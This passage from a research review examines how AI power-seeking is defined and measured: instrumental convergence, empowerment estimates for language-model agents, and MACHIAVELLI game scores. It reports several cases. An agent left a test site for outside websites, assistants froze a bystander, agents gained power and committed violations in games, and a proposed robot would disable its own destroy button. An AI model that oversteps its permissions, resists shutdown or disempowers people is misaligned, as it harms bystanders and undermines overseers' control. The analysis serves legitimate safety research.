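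The relations also cover several items on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery. If it could have got the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival is superior by inclusion. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can always act as if it hadn't learned anything. Money or computing time might expand an agent's lotteries in every direction, though Tarsney finds that connection weaker, since few resources help with every possible end.

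A company can also use inclusion to compare access rights on its server. If administrator rights allow everything an ordinary account does and more, they give an agent more power whatever its goals are, and the company doesn't have to choose a distribution of rewards to show this. But inclusion and interiority give no ranking when two sets of rights each allow something the other doesn't, and most real choices are like this.

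### A veto or two extra tickets

Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that a better definition can't fill all of these gaps. The proof works for three or more outcomes, and an example with four is enough to follow it.

Suppose a server will choose one of four backup programs by a draw in which each program has one ticket. The agent can either veto one program, which leaves the other three with a 1/3 chance each, or add two tickets for a program of its choice. That program would then hold three of the six tickets, giving it a 1/2 chance and each of the others a 1/6 chance.

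| Agent's goals | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the extra tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes one program (worth 0) and likes the rest (worth 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes one program (worth 1) and dislikes the rest (worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent vetoes the program it dislikes, which guarantees it a good result. The second agent prefers the tickets because it dislikes three programs and a veto would remove only one.

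These two kinds of agent don't count as random agents because their utilities are always exactly 0 or 1, but a small change fixes that. Suppose that in 99% of cases, one program is worth between 0 and 0.1 and the other three between 0.9 and 1, and in the remaining 1%, the four utilities can be anything. If every program is equally likely to be the disliked one, this distribution meets all three conditions, and at least 99% of agents choose the veto. The opposite distribution, with one liked program and three disliked ones, also meets the conditions, but at least 99% of its agents choose the tickets.

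A complete ranking must place the veto above the tickets, below them or level with them. Placing the veto higher fails for the second distribution, and placing the tickets higher fails for the first. Placing them level fails for both, because the odds would then have to be even. So no complete ranking is even weakly convergent.

A plausible measure can still assign a number to each option. Tarsney considers one that finds, for every set of outcomes, the highest probability the agent could give that set, then averages these probabilities. With four programs there are 16 sets, counting the empty one, and the average is 31/48 for both the veto and the tickets. A POWER-style average, with utilities drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, also ties them, at 3/5.

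Algebra shows that the agent takes the veto if its two middling programs are together worth more than its best and worst programs together. With independent, evenly spread utilities, this happens exactly half the time, so the tie predicts the odds correctly for that distribution, but it doesn't predict them for agents that are mostly easy to please or mostly hard to please. Even when the distribution is known, the move towards more POWER isn't always the likelier one, as Turner and colleagues' own counterexample showed.

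Proposition 5 still allows prediction. If researchers knew how training shapes a system's goals, they could calculate the odds of each choice. But Tarsney concludes that any notion of power that ignores where the goals come from will either leave some pairs of situations unranked or fail to predict which situation an agent chooses.

### Near-absolute power

Agents disagree less about which kind of power is better as the power on offer grows. An agent with absolute power could bring about its favourite outcome, or any other, with certainty, so no other position can be better for it. Small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly, so near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. If an agent could give any program a 97% chance and leave the others at 1% each, the agent that likes only one program would have an expected utility of 0.97, and the agent that dislikes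 only one would have 0.99.

Absolute power attracts almost every random agent if it is free. If the agent has to gamble for it, the decision depends on how good its present position is. Suppose a failed attempt leads to an outcome worth 0. Because absolute power is worth 1, the agent should try only if its chance of success is higher than its current expected utility:

| Present position | Chance of success needed, likes one program | Chance of success needed, dislikes one program |
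|---|---|---|
| One ticket each | Above 25% | Above 75% |
| Two extra tickets | Above 50% | Above 83% |
| Veto | Above 33% | Never worth trying |

An agent that already expects a good result has little reason to gamble, even if it cares only about its own goals. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be of little use in predicting what agents do in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people are far from having absolute power and seeking more can mean giving up a quiet private life. It would be more useful for predicting the behavior of an agent with superhuman abilities and a good chance of gaining absolute power.

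He leaves open how often agents would accept such gambles. An answer would need realistic estimates of the losses involved and a well-motivated distribution of goals, and neither exists yet. He adds that the exact probability may not matter much for policy, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

### Gallow's objection

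Gallow also asks what a rational agent with random desires would do, but he reaches a more sceptical conclusion. His assumptions about those desires are stronger in some respects. He assumes that every outcome has the same average value, that values above and below that average are equally likely, and that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. These assumptions exclude populations of mostly easy-to-please or mostly hard-to-please agents, so an agent is exactly as likely to choose the veto as the extra tickets.

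Under these assumptions, Gallow proves that in a one-off choice between any two acts, a random agent is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, he finds that those that leave less to chance are more likely to be the best. An act that might lead to any of a hundred outcomes is worth the average of a hundred random values, which is seldom very high or very low. An act with one certain outcome is therefore more often the best available, and also more often the worst. The bias can be small. In Gallow's example with three acts, the agent chooses them 38%, 33% and 29% of the time.

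Two more biases appear when choices come in sequence, the first towards keeping later choices open. Suppose an agent can either take today's prize or wait and choose one of four others. If the five values are independent draws from the same distribution, today's prize is the best only one time in five, so the agent waits four times in five. This agrees with Tarsney, because the options available after waiting include a relabelled copy of the option of taking today's prize, plus others.

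The second is towards keeping one's desires. An agent that changes its desires might later choose A when it now prefers B, while one that keeps them can choose either. In simple cases, this makes an agent more likely than not to keep its desires. Keeping one's desires is the only item on Bostrom's list that Gallow upholds. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

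Gallow denies that a bias towards more choices is a bias towards power or survival. He imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With up to ten rounds there are eleven plans, and only one takes the safe option immediately. An agent equally likely to adopt any of the plans would therefore play roulette in the first round ten times in eleven. The example shows that counting choices is different from counting years of life, but it depends on the safe option ending the game. A real agent that stayed alive would have other choices to make, and counting them could reverse the result.

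The biases can also work against each other. Suppose an agent can keep two options whose results are certain or trade them for three whose results are spread over many possible outcomes. Each of the three is worth close to the average outcome. At least one of the original two is better than average three times in four, so the agent usually keeps them. Gallow suspects that improving one's own thinking or technology often leaves more to chance, which would count against choosing to do so.

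Gallow's most serious challenge to Tarsney's positive results is his claim that a realistic description of an outcome should record which act led to it, because an agent may care about that. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of π might not want to interrupt that work to disempower humanity. If every outcome records the act behind it, two rival acts never lead to the same outcome, so neither can include the other's lotteries. Both versions of interiority also fail, because each act gives zero probability to the outcomes that record the other, so its probabilities can't be shifted in every direction. Only permuted inclusion can still rank the two acts, and it guarantees just weak convergence.

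How much this matters depends on the agent. A coarse description is accurate for a program that cares only whether the logs are tidy, not how they became tidy. Gallow's richer description suits agents that also care about their own conduct, but it doesn't remove convergence altogether, as his example of the prizes shows.

### Useful goals and pursued goals

Bostrom argues that because certain things would help with most goals, many agents will pursue them. Gallow rejects this inference. A billion dollars would help him with many of his aims, but he is unlikely to try to get it, because he wouldn't want to spend the time and might fail anyway. Thorstad calls the first claim Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit. The argument for existential risk needs a third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that many agents would pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Sharadin argues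 in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's also need an account of what it is to promote a goal.

Tarsney's definitions concern what an agent chooses, so his positive results apply to Goal Pursuit, but only where his relations rank the options. Having to give something up to gain power tends to remove that ranking. If the path to a billion dollars rules out spending the next ten years with one's family, it no longer includes every lottery that the ordinary path does. Inclusion then doesn't apply, and Tarsney and Gallow agree that one would have to know the person's goals to predict the choice. Near-absolute power comes closest to supporting the third claim, but even then the agent must have a good chance of success or a poor alternative.

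Thorstad accepts that AI systems will often be misaligned to some degree. A system that valued human tea-drinking slightly too much would be misaligned but would hardly be a threat. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so much that getting it would outweigh the harm. He sees no good argument yet that ordinary training errors will grow that large.

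Thorstad also doubts that rearranging an agent's values shows much about how it is likely to act. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a man who prefers robbery, but Thorstad couldn't easily have become that man. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favour a crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. Tarsney's symmetry condition is open to the same objection if someone applies it to a trained system, though Tarsney doesn't. He offers no argument that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and he thinks it unclear whether reliable alignment will be hard.

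Another of Thorstad's examples affects some of Tarsney's relations more than others. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Developers could then remove the danger by telling their systems about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because an agent would see all the dream states as much the same, then counting states was already a poor way to predict whether agents would avoid shutdown.

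Permuted inclusion has the same weakness. With 100 final outcomes inside Dreamland and 10 outside, a random agent that could pick any of them would enter Dreamland about 91% of the time. Inclusion and interiority avoid this problem because extra dream states don't let the agent bring about anything outside Dreamland, but they do so by ranking far fewer options.

An agent might also have an intrinsic aversion to seeking power. Tarsney thinks that such aversions would rule out absolute convergence, since a strong enough aversion could outweigh any gain. Weaker forms of convergence might still hold, because someone who knows nothing about an agent has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it. That reasoning applies only if we know nothing about the agent. Developers try to train their systems to stay within their permissions, and if that training has any effect,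 an aversion is more likely than an attraction.

None of the four relations measures power over other people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could change the toppings just by asking. Each has absolute power over the order, and the others' power doesn't reduce it. He expects power to become at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves it to others to establish when seeking power would mean disempowering someone else. Gallow points out that removing people might even leave an agent with fewer choices, because other decision-makers tend to create new decisions for it. An extra login on the server might not change the administrator's options, or it might let the agent lock her out. Finding out which would require comparing her lotteries before and after, as well as the agent's.

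## Empowerment, a measure of influence that needs no goals

Tarsney's relations leave many pairs of situations unranked, and POWER, which averages over goals, depends on the probability someone assigns to each goal. Empowerment does not use goals. It measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can affect its later state.

### Bits of influence

The measure uses mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a robot is equally likely to end up in any of four rooms. Finding it takes two yes-or-no questions, so the uncertainty is two bits. If each of four buttons sends the robot to a different room, learning which button it pressed removes all the uncertainty, so the button and the room share two bits of information. If the buttons do nothing, the button and the room share no information.

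Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much "control or influence" an agent has, as *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) recounts. In their definition, the agent fixes a sequence of n actions in advance, and its empowerment is the most information that the sequence can carry about what comes after it:

empowerment = maximum over p(A) of I(A; S)

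Here A is the sequence of actions, p(A) is a rule for choosing sequences at random, S is the later state, and I is mutual information. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity and use it to calculate how much information a noisy telephone line can carry.

Suppose an agent on a grid can stay where it is or move one cell up, down, left or right. From an interior cell, its five actions lead to five different cells, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner, two moves hit a wall and leave it in place, so it can reach only three cells and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If it chose its five actions equally often in the corner, it would stay put three times in five, and its actions would carry only 1.4 bits. Empowerment is therefore calculated with whichever rule for choosing actions makes them carry the most information. This rule is used only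 to score the situation, and *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, distinguishes it from how an empowerment-driven agent behaves.

When nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. It is zero if every action leads to the same next state, as *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) points out. Randomness lowers empowerment. If an agent has two options and gets the one it didn't choose 10% of the time, its empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.53.

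### Ten trivial switches

An agent that can set ten light switches can reach 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, so it has ten bits of empowerment. An agent whose only choice is whether to shut itself down can reach two states, so it has one bit. By this measure, control of the lights gives ten times as much influence as the choice to shut down. If the first agent could also shut itself down instead of setting the lights, it would have 1,025 possible outcomes, and its empowerment would rise by about a thousandth of a bit.

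With POWER, a designer can correct for this by giving more weight to the goals that shutdown affects. Empowerment has no goals to weight.

The measure does reflect shutdown in another way, because an agent that is off has no empowerment. Suppose an administrator switches the first agent off half the time, whatever it does, before it can touch the lights. Its choices then have no effect half the time, and its empowerment drops to five bits. It would double its empowerment by taking control of the switch from the administrator. Empowerment can therefore reflect a reason to resist being switched off, but the measured size of that reason depends on how many other things the agent could do, however trivial.

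Empowerment also depends on the horizon, the number of steps ahead at which it is measured. One step ahead, an agent on a web page with ten links, each to a page with no links of its own, has 3.3 bits of empowerment. An agent on a login page, where it can either log in or wait, has 1 bit. If logging in opens a site with 100 pages, the second agent has about 6.7 bits two steps ahead, while the first still has 3.3. A short horizon therefore misses the actions that matter most for gaining power, but lengthening it makes the calculation much harder because the number of action sequences multiplies with every step.

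A researcher also has to decide what counts as a different state. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) handles this with a "sensor" that selects the parts of the state an agent seeks to control. If the sensor leaves out the ten lights, their ten bits are no longer counted. Including too much is just as bad. Suppose the log-tidying agent works on a server that records every command, including those that fail. With 20 possible commands and ten steps, each sequence leaves a different log file, so the agent has 10 × log₂ 20, or about 43 bits, whether it has administrator rights or an ordinary account. To make the measure distinguish the two accounts, a researcher would have to exclude the log, which still requires a judgment about what matters.

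### Estimating influence from text

Nobody has a complete model of a working website, so nobody can calculate the capacity for a language model that browses one. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured something easier, called effective empowerment:

effective empowerment = average over visited states of I(action; later state | current state)

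This formula uses the agent's own actions instead of maximizing over possible ones, and it averages over the states the agent visits. It draws the later state at random from the rest of the run, with nearer steps more likely. Song and colleagues hoped that this measure would track general capability without the hand-written test tasks that capability scores require. They had some theoretical support. If rewards are spread evenly over all states, and the agent can reach every state and tends to choose better actions, then high effective empowerment guarantees at least a certain average reward, but real tasks seldom spread their rewards so evenly.

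The method, EELMA, uses a language model to turn each observation and action into a list of numbers, with similar meanings close together. It then trains a network to take what the agent observed at one step and pick out what it observed later from a batch that includes observations from other runs. The network does this with and without information about the action, and the difference between the two scores estimates how much the action helps to predict the future. If knowing the action raises the chance of a certain later page from 10% to 40%, that step contributes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If it lowers the chance from 10% to 5%, the step contributes −1 bit. The estimate is the average over many steps.

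Song and colleagues first tried the method on text versions of two games. In one, an agent moves around a grid with boxes in the way. In the other, the Tower of Hanoi, it moves disks between three rods. Both games are small enough to calculate effective empowerment directly by counting what followed each action. The method ranked states similarly to this direct calculation, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. In the grid game, agents shut in by fixed boxes scored lowest, agents with an open route scored higher, and agents that could move the boxes scored highest.

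In the text versions of the games, the counting method is sensitive to how a state is described. It treats "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as two states, although they mean the same thing. When the researchers had a language model reword the observations, the counting method's typical error was 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 in the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 for EELMA. However, an appendix to the paper gives EELMA's average estimate for the reworded Tower of Hanoi as 0.025 bits when the true value is 0.295, which is hard to reconcile with a typical error of 0.13.

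Removing the instruction to reason before acting cut effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Giving the model its last three responses, instead of none, raised effective empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Larger Qwen2.5 models scored higher than smaller ones, but size had no clear effect in the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families. Across these comparisons, effective empowerment correlated strongly with average reward, discounted so that quick successes count for more.

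### Websites and customer service

Results were more mixed in realistic settings. Song and colleagues tested four models on WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites where agents carry out errands such as finding the price range of a printer. Empowerment correlated with discounted reward at 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the four sites, but showed no relationship on the shopping site. They suggest that the models could easily move around the shopping site but had difficulty reasoning about prices.

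Much depends on which measure of performance one compares. These are the results for three of the models on the site that imitates Reddit, a discussion forum:

| Model | Success rate | Discounted reward | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5% | 0.015 | 0.42 bits |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 0.054 | 0.71 bits |
| o3 | 17% | 0.032 | 0.39 bits |

The model that completed the most tasks had the lowest empowerment. Taking more steps than GPT-4o lowered its discounted reward, but that reward was still higher than GPT-4o-mini's. A fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, did poorly on these tasks yet had fairly high empowerment, because in 43 of 106 runs it left the simulated site for outside websites. Song and colleagues treat this score as inflated, which is right if empowerment is meant to measure capability, but less clearly right if it is meant to measure power, because a developer would want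 to know that a model had gone outside the test.

Empowerment's correlation with discounted reward was only 0.39 across all 16 combinations of model and site. It was 0.71 across six combinations on τ-bench, a test of customer service in which agents use software tools. With so few points, neither correlation would pass the usual test of statistical significance, although simpler measures, such as how varied an agent's actions were, mostly did worse. On τ-bench's airline tasks, empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, but on its retail tasks, where every model failed at least 93% of the time, empowerment fell with model size. The smaller models invented tool calls, and each call produced a different error message, so their actions carried plenty of information about what they would observe next even when the calls failed.

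For safety, the most interesting result is about single actions. The researchers changed one site so that the agent had to find a username and password and log in before it could do its work. GPT-4o with a one-step memory managed this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, while typing invalid ones scored −0.09. (True mutual information can't be negative, but the estimate can.) The method identified a step that gave the agent access to much more of the site, even though nobody had labelled logging in as important and it earned no reward.

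A monitor might use such scores to flag important actions without a list of them prepared in advance. But the agent needed to log in to do what its users had asked, so a high score doesn't show that it was seeking power, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. The method could also miss the act a server administrator fears most. If the log-tidying agent creates a spare login and never uses it during the run, its later observations will hardly change. And if it does this in three runs out of a hundred, EELMA has very few examples to learn from.

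### Different reasons for a zero

Because effective empowerment uses the agent's own behavior, it mixes capability, situation and propensity. Consider only the choice of whether to create an extra login, and suppose that the agent's record shows afterwards whether the login exists. An agent with administrator rights that knows the commands then has one bit of empowerment in the original sense. Its effective empowerment depends on how often it creates the login:

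| Agent | Tries to create a login | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Half the time | 0 |
| Administrator, doesn't know the commands | Half the time | 0 |
| Administrator, knows the commands | Never | 0 |
| Administrator, knows the commands | 3% of the time | 0.19 bits |
| Administrator, knows the commands | Half the time | 1 bit |
| Administrator, knows the commands | Always | 0 |

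The first zero is due to the agent's situation, the second to its lack of ability, and the third to its propensity. The third is the most troubling because an agent that always creates a login scores the same as one that never does. In both cases, anyone who knows how the agent behaves learns nothing new from seeing it act. Song and colleagues gave their agents many different tasks, so that even a consistent agent would do different things in different runs. The score therefore depends on the tasks too, though the estimator never uses them.

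To separate the causes, a researcher would have to change one at a time. Running the same model with two sets of permissions would show the effect of the situation, and telling it to use its permissions would show some of what it can do but normally doesn't. The original definition of empowerment removes propensity by taking the maximum, but like POWER, it assumes that the agent can find the best way to act.

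### Raising people's power instead

A measure that needs no goals is also attractive for designing AI assistants, because an assistant could try to increase a person's influence over events without having to guess what the person wants. Several researchers have trained assistants on versions of this idea, but the problem of the switches applies directly to it.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which maximising a person's empowerment leaves them unable to reach any of their possible goals. The person has one of four possible goals and three steps to reach it. The assistant can make the goals reachable, or it can block them and switch on a board of seven toggles that affect nothing else. With the board, the person can flip one toggle or none at each step, which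 makes 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the goals, the person can reach one of four at any of three steps, or none, which makes 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the board. It would still do so if empowerment counted only final states, as in the 2005 definition, because the board gives 6 bits and the goals give 2.3.

Mutual information also does not depend on whether controls do what people expect. If someone rewires a lift so that every button leads to the wrong floor, the buttons still carry as much information about the floor as before.

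Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore put goals back in. An earlier version of their proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), gave a robot no reward except an aggregate of human power. The robot doesn't try to learn what anyone actually wants. It has a list of goals people might have and a model of how they would act on each. For every goal g, it calculates C(g), the chance that the person would reach the goal if they pursued it, discounted for delay. One person's power is then:

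individual power = log₂ of the sum over goals of C(g)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With that value, someone who can reliably reach either of two goals has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone with a 50% chance at each of four goals has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits, so the measure gives more weight to goals that people can reach reliably. On the toggle board, the person has no chance of reaching any goal and therefore has no power.

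The next step combines people's power in a way that protects the weakest. At one setting of the formula, if two people have one bit of power each, no increase in the first person's power can make up for the second person losing theirs. Heitzig and Potham derive these formulas from explicit axioms and acknowledge that some of the axioms may seem extreme.

The paper also works out how such a robot would behave in small models. It would limit the number of options it offers, because people choose badly from long menus. If a person made mistakes 10% of the time, it would ask them to confirm an order once before carrying it out. It would usually let people pause it, but under most settings it would disable a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently reduce the power of the people it helps. The paper adds, less formally, that the robot might give people false beliefs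 about one another or gain more power for itself than for them.

Self-preservation, the first goal on Bostrom's list, therefore returns in a system designed to serve people. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure this is undesirable, since the robot would resist being destroyed only when it calculated that people would be worse off without it. But people are most likely to want to destroy the robot when they think its calculations are wrong, and then its estimate of their power is a poor reason to stop them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn that a robot that can influence the list of goals used to compute its score can raise the score by changing the list.

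### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that raises one person's influence may lower someone else's, even if it isn't trying to. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this on small grids shared by a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained assistants either to raise the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Then they compared the bystander's effective empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander lost influence:

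| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to help with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

A more capable assistant didn't always do more harm. Assistants that worked from the user's inferred goal repeatedly froze the bystander, probably because the bystander's movements got in the way. Assistants that raised the user's empowerment froze the bystander less often. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because these assistants' calculations already treated the bystander as moving at random.

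The percentages count any loss of influence, however small, and they depend on the comparison with a random assistant. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. A random assistant would sometimes move the box by accident, so the trained assistant counted as reducing the bystander's influence just by leaving the box there. As with the baselines in Turner's penalty, a different comparison could change whether the same behavior counts as a loss of influence.

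Still, the experiment measures how one agent's actions change what another can do, which Tarsney's relations leave out. Yang and colleagues also tried training the assistant to raise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts in which the original assistant had reduced the bystander's influence, the new one increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward as a result. The sum gave both people equal weight, and the measure can't be used to decide whether that is right for an assistant that only one of them has asked for help.

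## Counting gains in power in text games

POWER and empowerment describe what an agent could bring about. Researchers can also let an agent act and add up the power it gains. MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues released in 2023, does this with 134 text adventure games. The agent reads a scene, picks one of several actions and reads the result. The games contain more than 572,000 scenes and offer many chances to lie, steal or take control of others without harming anyone outside the game.

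### From a choice to a score

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, explain the scoring and apply it to several kinds of agent. The labels on a scene record game points, achievements and three kinds of unwanted behavior. The first is ethical violations, of which there are thirteen types, including deception, theft and killing. The second is disutility, which counts the scenes where the player makes other characters worse off. The third is power, which has four sources:

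| Source of power | What the annotator rates |
|---|---|
| Physical | The physical impact of the player's actions |
| Money | Their economic impact |
| Well-being | How well off each character in the scene is |
| Social influence | How much direct influence the player exerts, and over how many characters |

Mujtaba and colleagues used reference labels that combine the judgements of several experts. Crowdworkers had also labelled scenes, and when the researchers trained software to predict the labels, they discarded the examples on which the crowdworkers had reached no consensus. This makes the training data cleaner but leaves out the ambiguous cases, where a measure of power is most open to dispute.

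The benchmark adds the four sources together, scene by scene:

power of a playthrough = sum over scenes of (physical + money + well-being + social influence)

An agent's total is the average over several playthroughs. Mujtaba and colleagues divide it by the average over 1,000 playthroughs for an agent that picks actions at random, then multiply by 100. A score of 100 therefore means the agent gained as much power as the random agent did on average.

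*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that an action in these games always leads to the same next scene, so a researcher can read the labels for a choice from the scene that follows it. Suppose the player bribes the captain of a city gate. In the next scene, the captain waves the player through, and the annotators have given it 2 for social influence, 1 for money and 0 for the other two sources. The bribe adds 3 to the total. If the whole playthrough comes to 60 and random play averages 40, the agent scores 150. Without those 3 points it would have scored 142.5. The bribe also counts as one violation, for manipulation. (The numbers are invented.)

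This score measures only the influence that the player exerts. The log-tidying agent would score nothing for a spare login it never used, even though the login widens the range of outcomes the agent could bring about. It might score every night for deleting old files. Because well-being is one of the four sources, an agent that makes other characters happier may also score as more powerful.

### Agents trained for points, and ways to restrain them

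Mujtaba and colleagues tested their agents on ten of the benchmark's 30 test games. They trained one agent for 50,000 steps on each game to earn as many points as possible. They trained a second agent the same way but added an "artificial conscience", a separate model that predicts how immoral, harmful or power-seeking each action is. When a prediction passes a threshold, the method subtracts a penalty from the value the agent gives that action. Turner's penalty, by contrast, needs no labels because it compares the agent's own future prospects.

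Two more agents used Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, instead of GPT-4, which Pan and colleagues had used. One was prompted to complete achievements and maximise its points, and the other to be kind and honest and not to be power-hungry.

The researchers' own method steers the point-trained agent after training. They trained classifiers to predict each label from the text of a scene and an action, then mixed the classifiers' preferences with the agent's:

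chance of an action = (1 − α) × agent's chance + α × classifier's chance

If the agent would take the bribe 80% of the time and the probability derived from the classifier is 20%, then at α = 0.5 the steered agent takes it half the time.

| Agent | Points (% of those available) | Power | Disutility | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 164 | 177 | 162 |
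| Trained with a conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 96 | 102 | 100 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 88 | 96 | 95 |
| Language model, told to score | 12.8 | 101 | 98 | 104 |
| Language model, told to be good | 12.4 | 99 | 101 | 97 |

(The researchers steered on one label at a time, so the steered agents' points, power and violations are averages over several agents.)

In these ten games, training for points raised power by 64%, but the conscience removed 90% of that increase and kept 89% of the improvement in points over random play. Steering at α = 0.5 lowered power slightly further but kept only a fifth of the improvement in points.

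The point-trained agent's scores varied so much between games that, for each of the four sources of power, the standard deviation was about as large as the average. Its money score, for example, averaged 151 with a standard deviation of 144. With only ten games, that is too much variation to be confident that the agent would gain more power than random play in a new set of games.

The language models scored close to 100 on power, but this is weak evidence of restraint because they earned barely more points than random play. They also played each game without practice, while the agents trained to earn points had practiced on the same games Mujtaba and colleagues used to test them.

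The prompt to be good lowered social influence from 99 to 84 but raised the well-being source from 101 to 104, and total power hardly changed. A model may therefore gain "power" by following an instruction to be kind. The total also gives the most weight to whichever source random play collects most of, because the benchmark adds the sources before dividing by random play's total. If all four sources had counted equally, total power would have been about 96 instead of 99.

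### Steering towards power and away from it

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that there is a necessary trade-off between reward and ethical behavior. But they also ran the steering in reverse, towards the unwanted labels, and those results suggest another explanation for much of the lost reward:

| Steering of the point-trained agent | Points | Power | Social influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7 | 164 | 167 |
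| Away from the labels, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 103 | 95 |
| Towards the labels, α = 0.2 | 19.3 | 109 | 113 |
| Away from the labels, α = 0.8 | 13.0 | 90 | 70 |
| Towards the labels, α = 0.8 | 14.4 | 113 | 129 |

The agent lost about as many points when steered towards bad behavior as when steered away from it, so good behavior can't be the main reason for the loss. More likely, any interference makes the agent worse at a game it has learned. Even when steered towards power, the agent ended up with far less power than it did without steering.

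One possible reason is that the scores are totals. An agent that gets further into a game, or goes round in a loop, passes through more labelled scenes and so accumulates more power, disutility and violations. The point-trained agent scored 62% to 77% above random play on all three. Playing more scenes could produce much of that rise, even if the agent behaved no worse in each one. Dividing each score by the number of scenes would help to separate the effect of playing more scenes from that of behaving worse in each. Playing more scenes might also partly explain Ren and colleagues' finding that more capable chat models scored as more power-seeking in these games.

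Steering with the classifiers made some difference. At α = 0.2, social influence was 18 points higher with steering towards it than away from it, and at α = 0.8 the gap was 59 points. But the classifiers were imprecise. Their published accuracy figures imply that only about 11% to 30% of the choices they flagged for a source of power had that label.

The trade-off also depends on what the games' authors chose to reward. If a game gives points for winning a throne, an agent has to seek power to earn them, while points for a quiet life would have the opposite effect. Neither game is therefore evidence of how often seeking power helps an agent outside that game.

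### Forced choices and characters

An agent can't always avoid actions labeled as violations, because some scenes offer no other option and some achievements require them. Mujtaba and colleagues tested an agent that could read the labels and used them to avoid one kind of behavior at a time. It still collected 31% as much social influence as random play and 56% as much physical power. A low score is therefore best compared with the lowest score the game allows rather than with zero.

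The story may also encourage the behavior that is counted against the model. One of the ten games is called *Undercover Agent*, and an undercover agent has to deceive people. The prompts describe the character the model is playing, and lying in such a game doesn't make a person dishonest. But companies also give AI agents roles at work, so a model that abandons its usual restraint whenever it has a role would be a concern. A researcher could distinguish role-playing from a general propensity by presenting the same decision in a story and as an ordinary request, then comparing the answers.

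### Labels that the text doesn't show

Another difficulty is that the wording of a choice may give little indication of its label. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*, encountered this while testing Jev, a commercial model that answers questions about a text with probabilities. They used a version of MACHIAVELLI in which a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, had chosen between two actions in each scene. The benchmark marked the choice as power-seeking if the chosen action's annotated consequences contained more violations than the other action's. Jev had to estimate which action was worse using only the scene and the two options.

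In one scene, the player could find a quiet place for an afternoon nap or pretend to be a rich person on the guest list. Jev gave a 97% probability that pretending was worse, but the benchmark marked the nap as more power-seeking. In another scene, the benchmark marked a simple statement of readiness as worse than asking how to sabotage the mission.

Labels like these can be defended because power depends on what an agent brings about, so the nap should be judged by where it leads rather than how it sounds. But the same label can be evidence of different things in different agents. An agent that has practised the game thousands of times may have learned that the nap leads to power. If a language model chooses the nap when reading the scene for the first time, that is poor evidence that it wants power.

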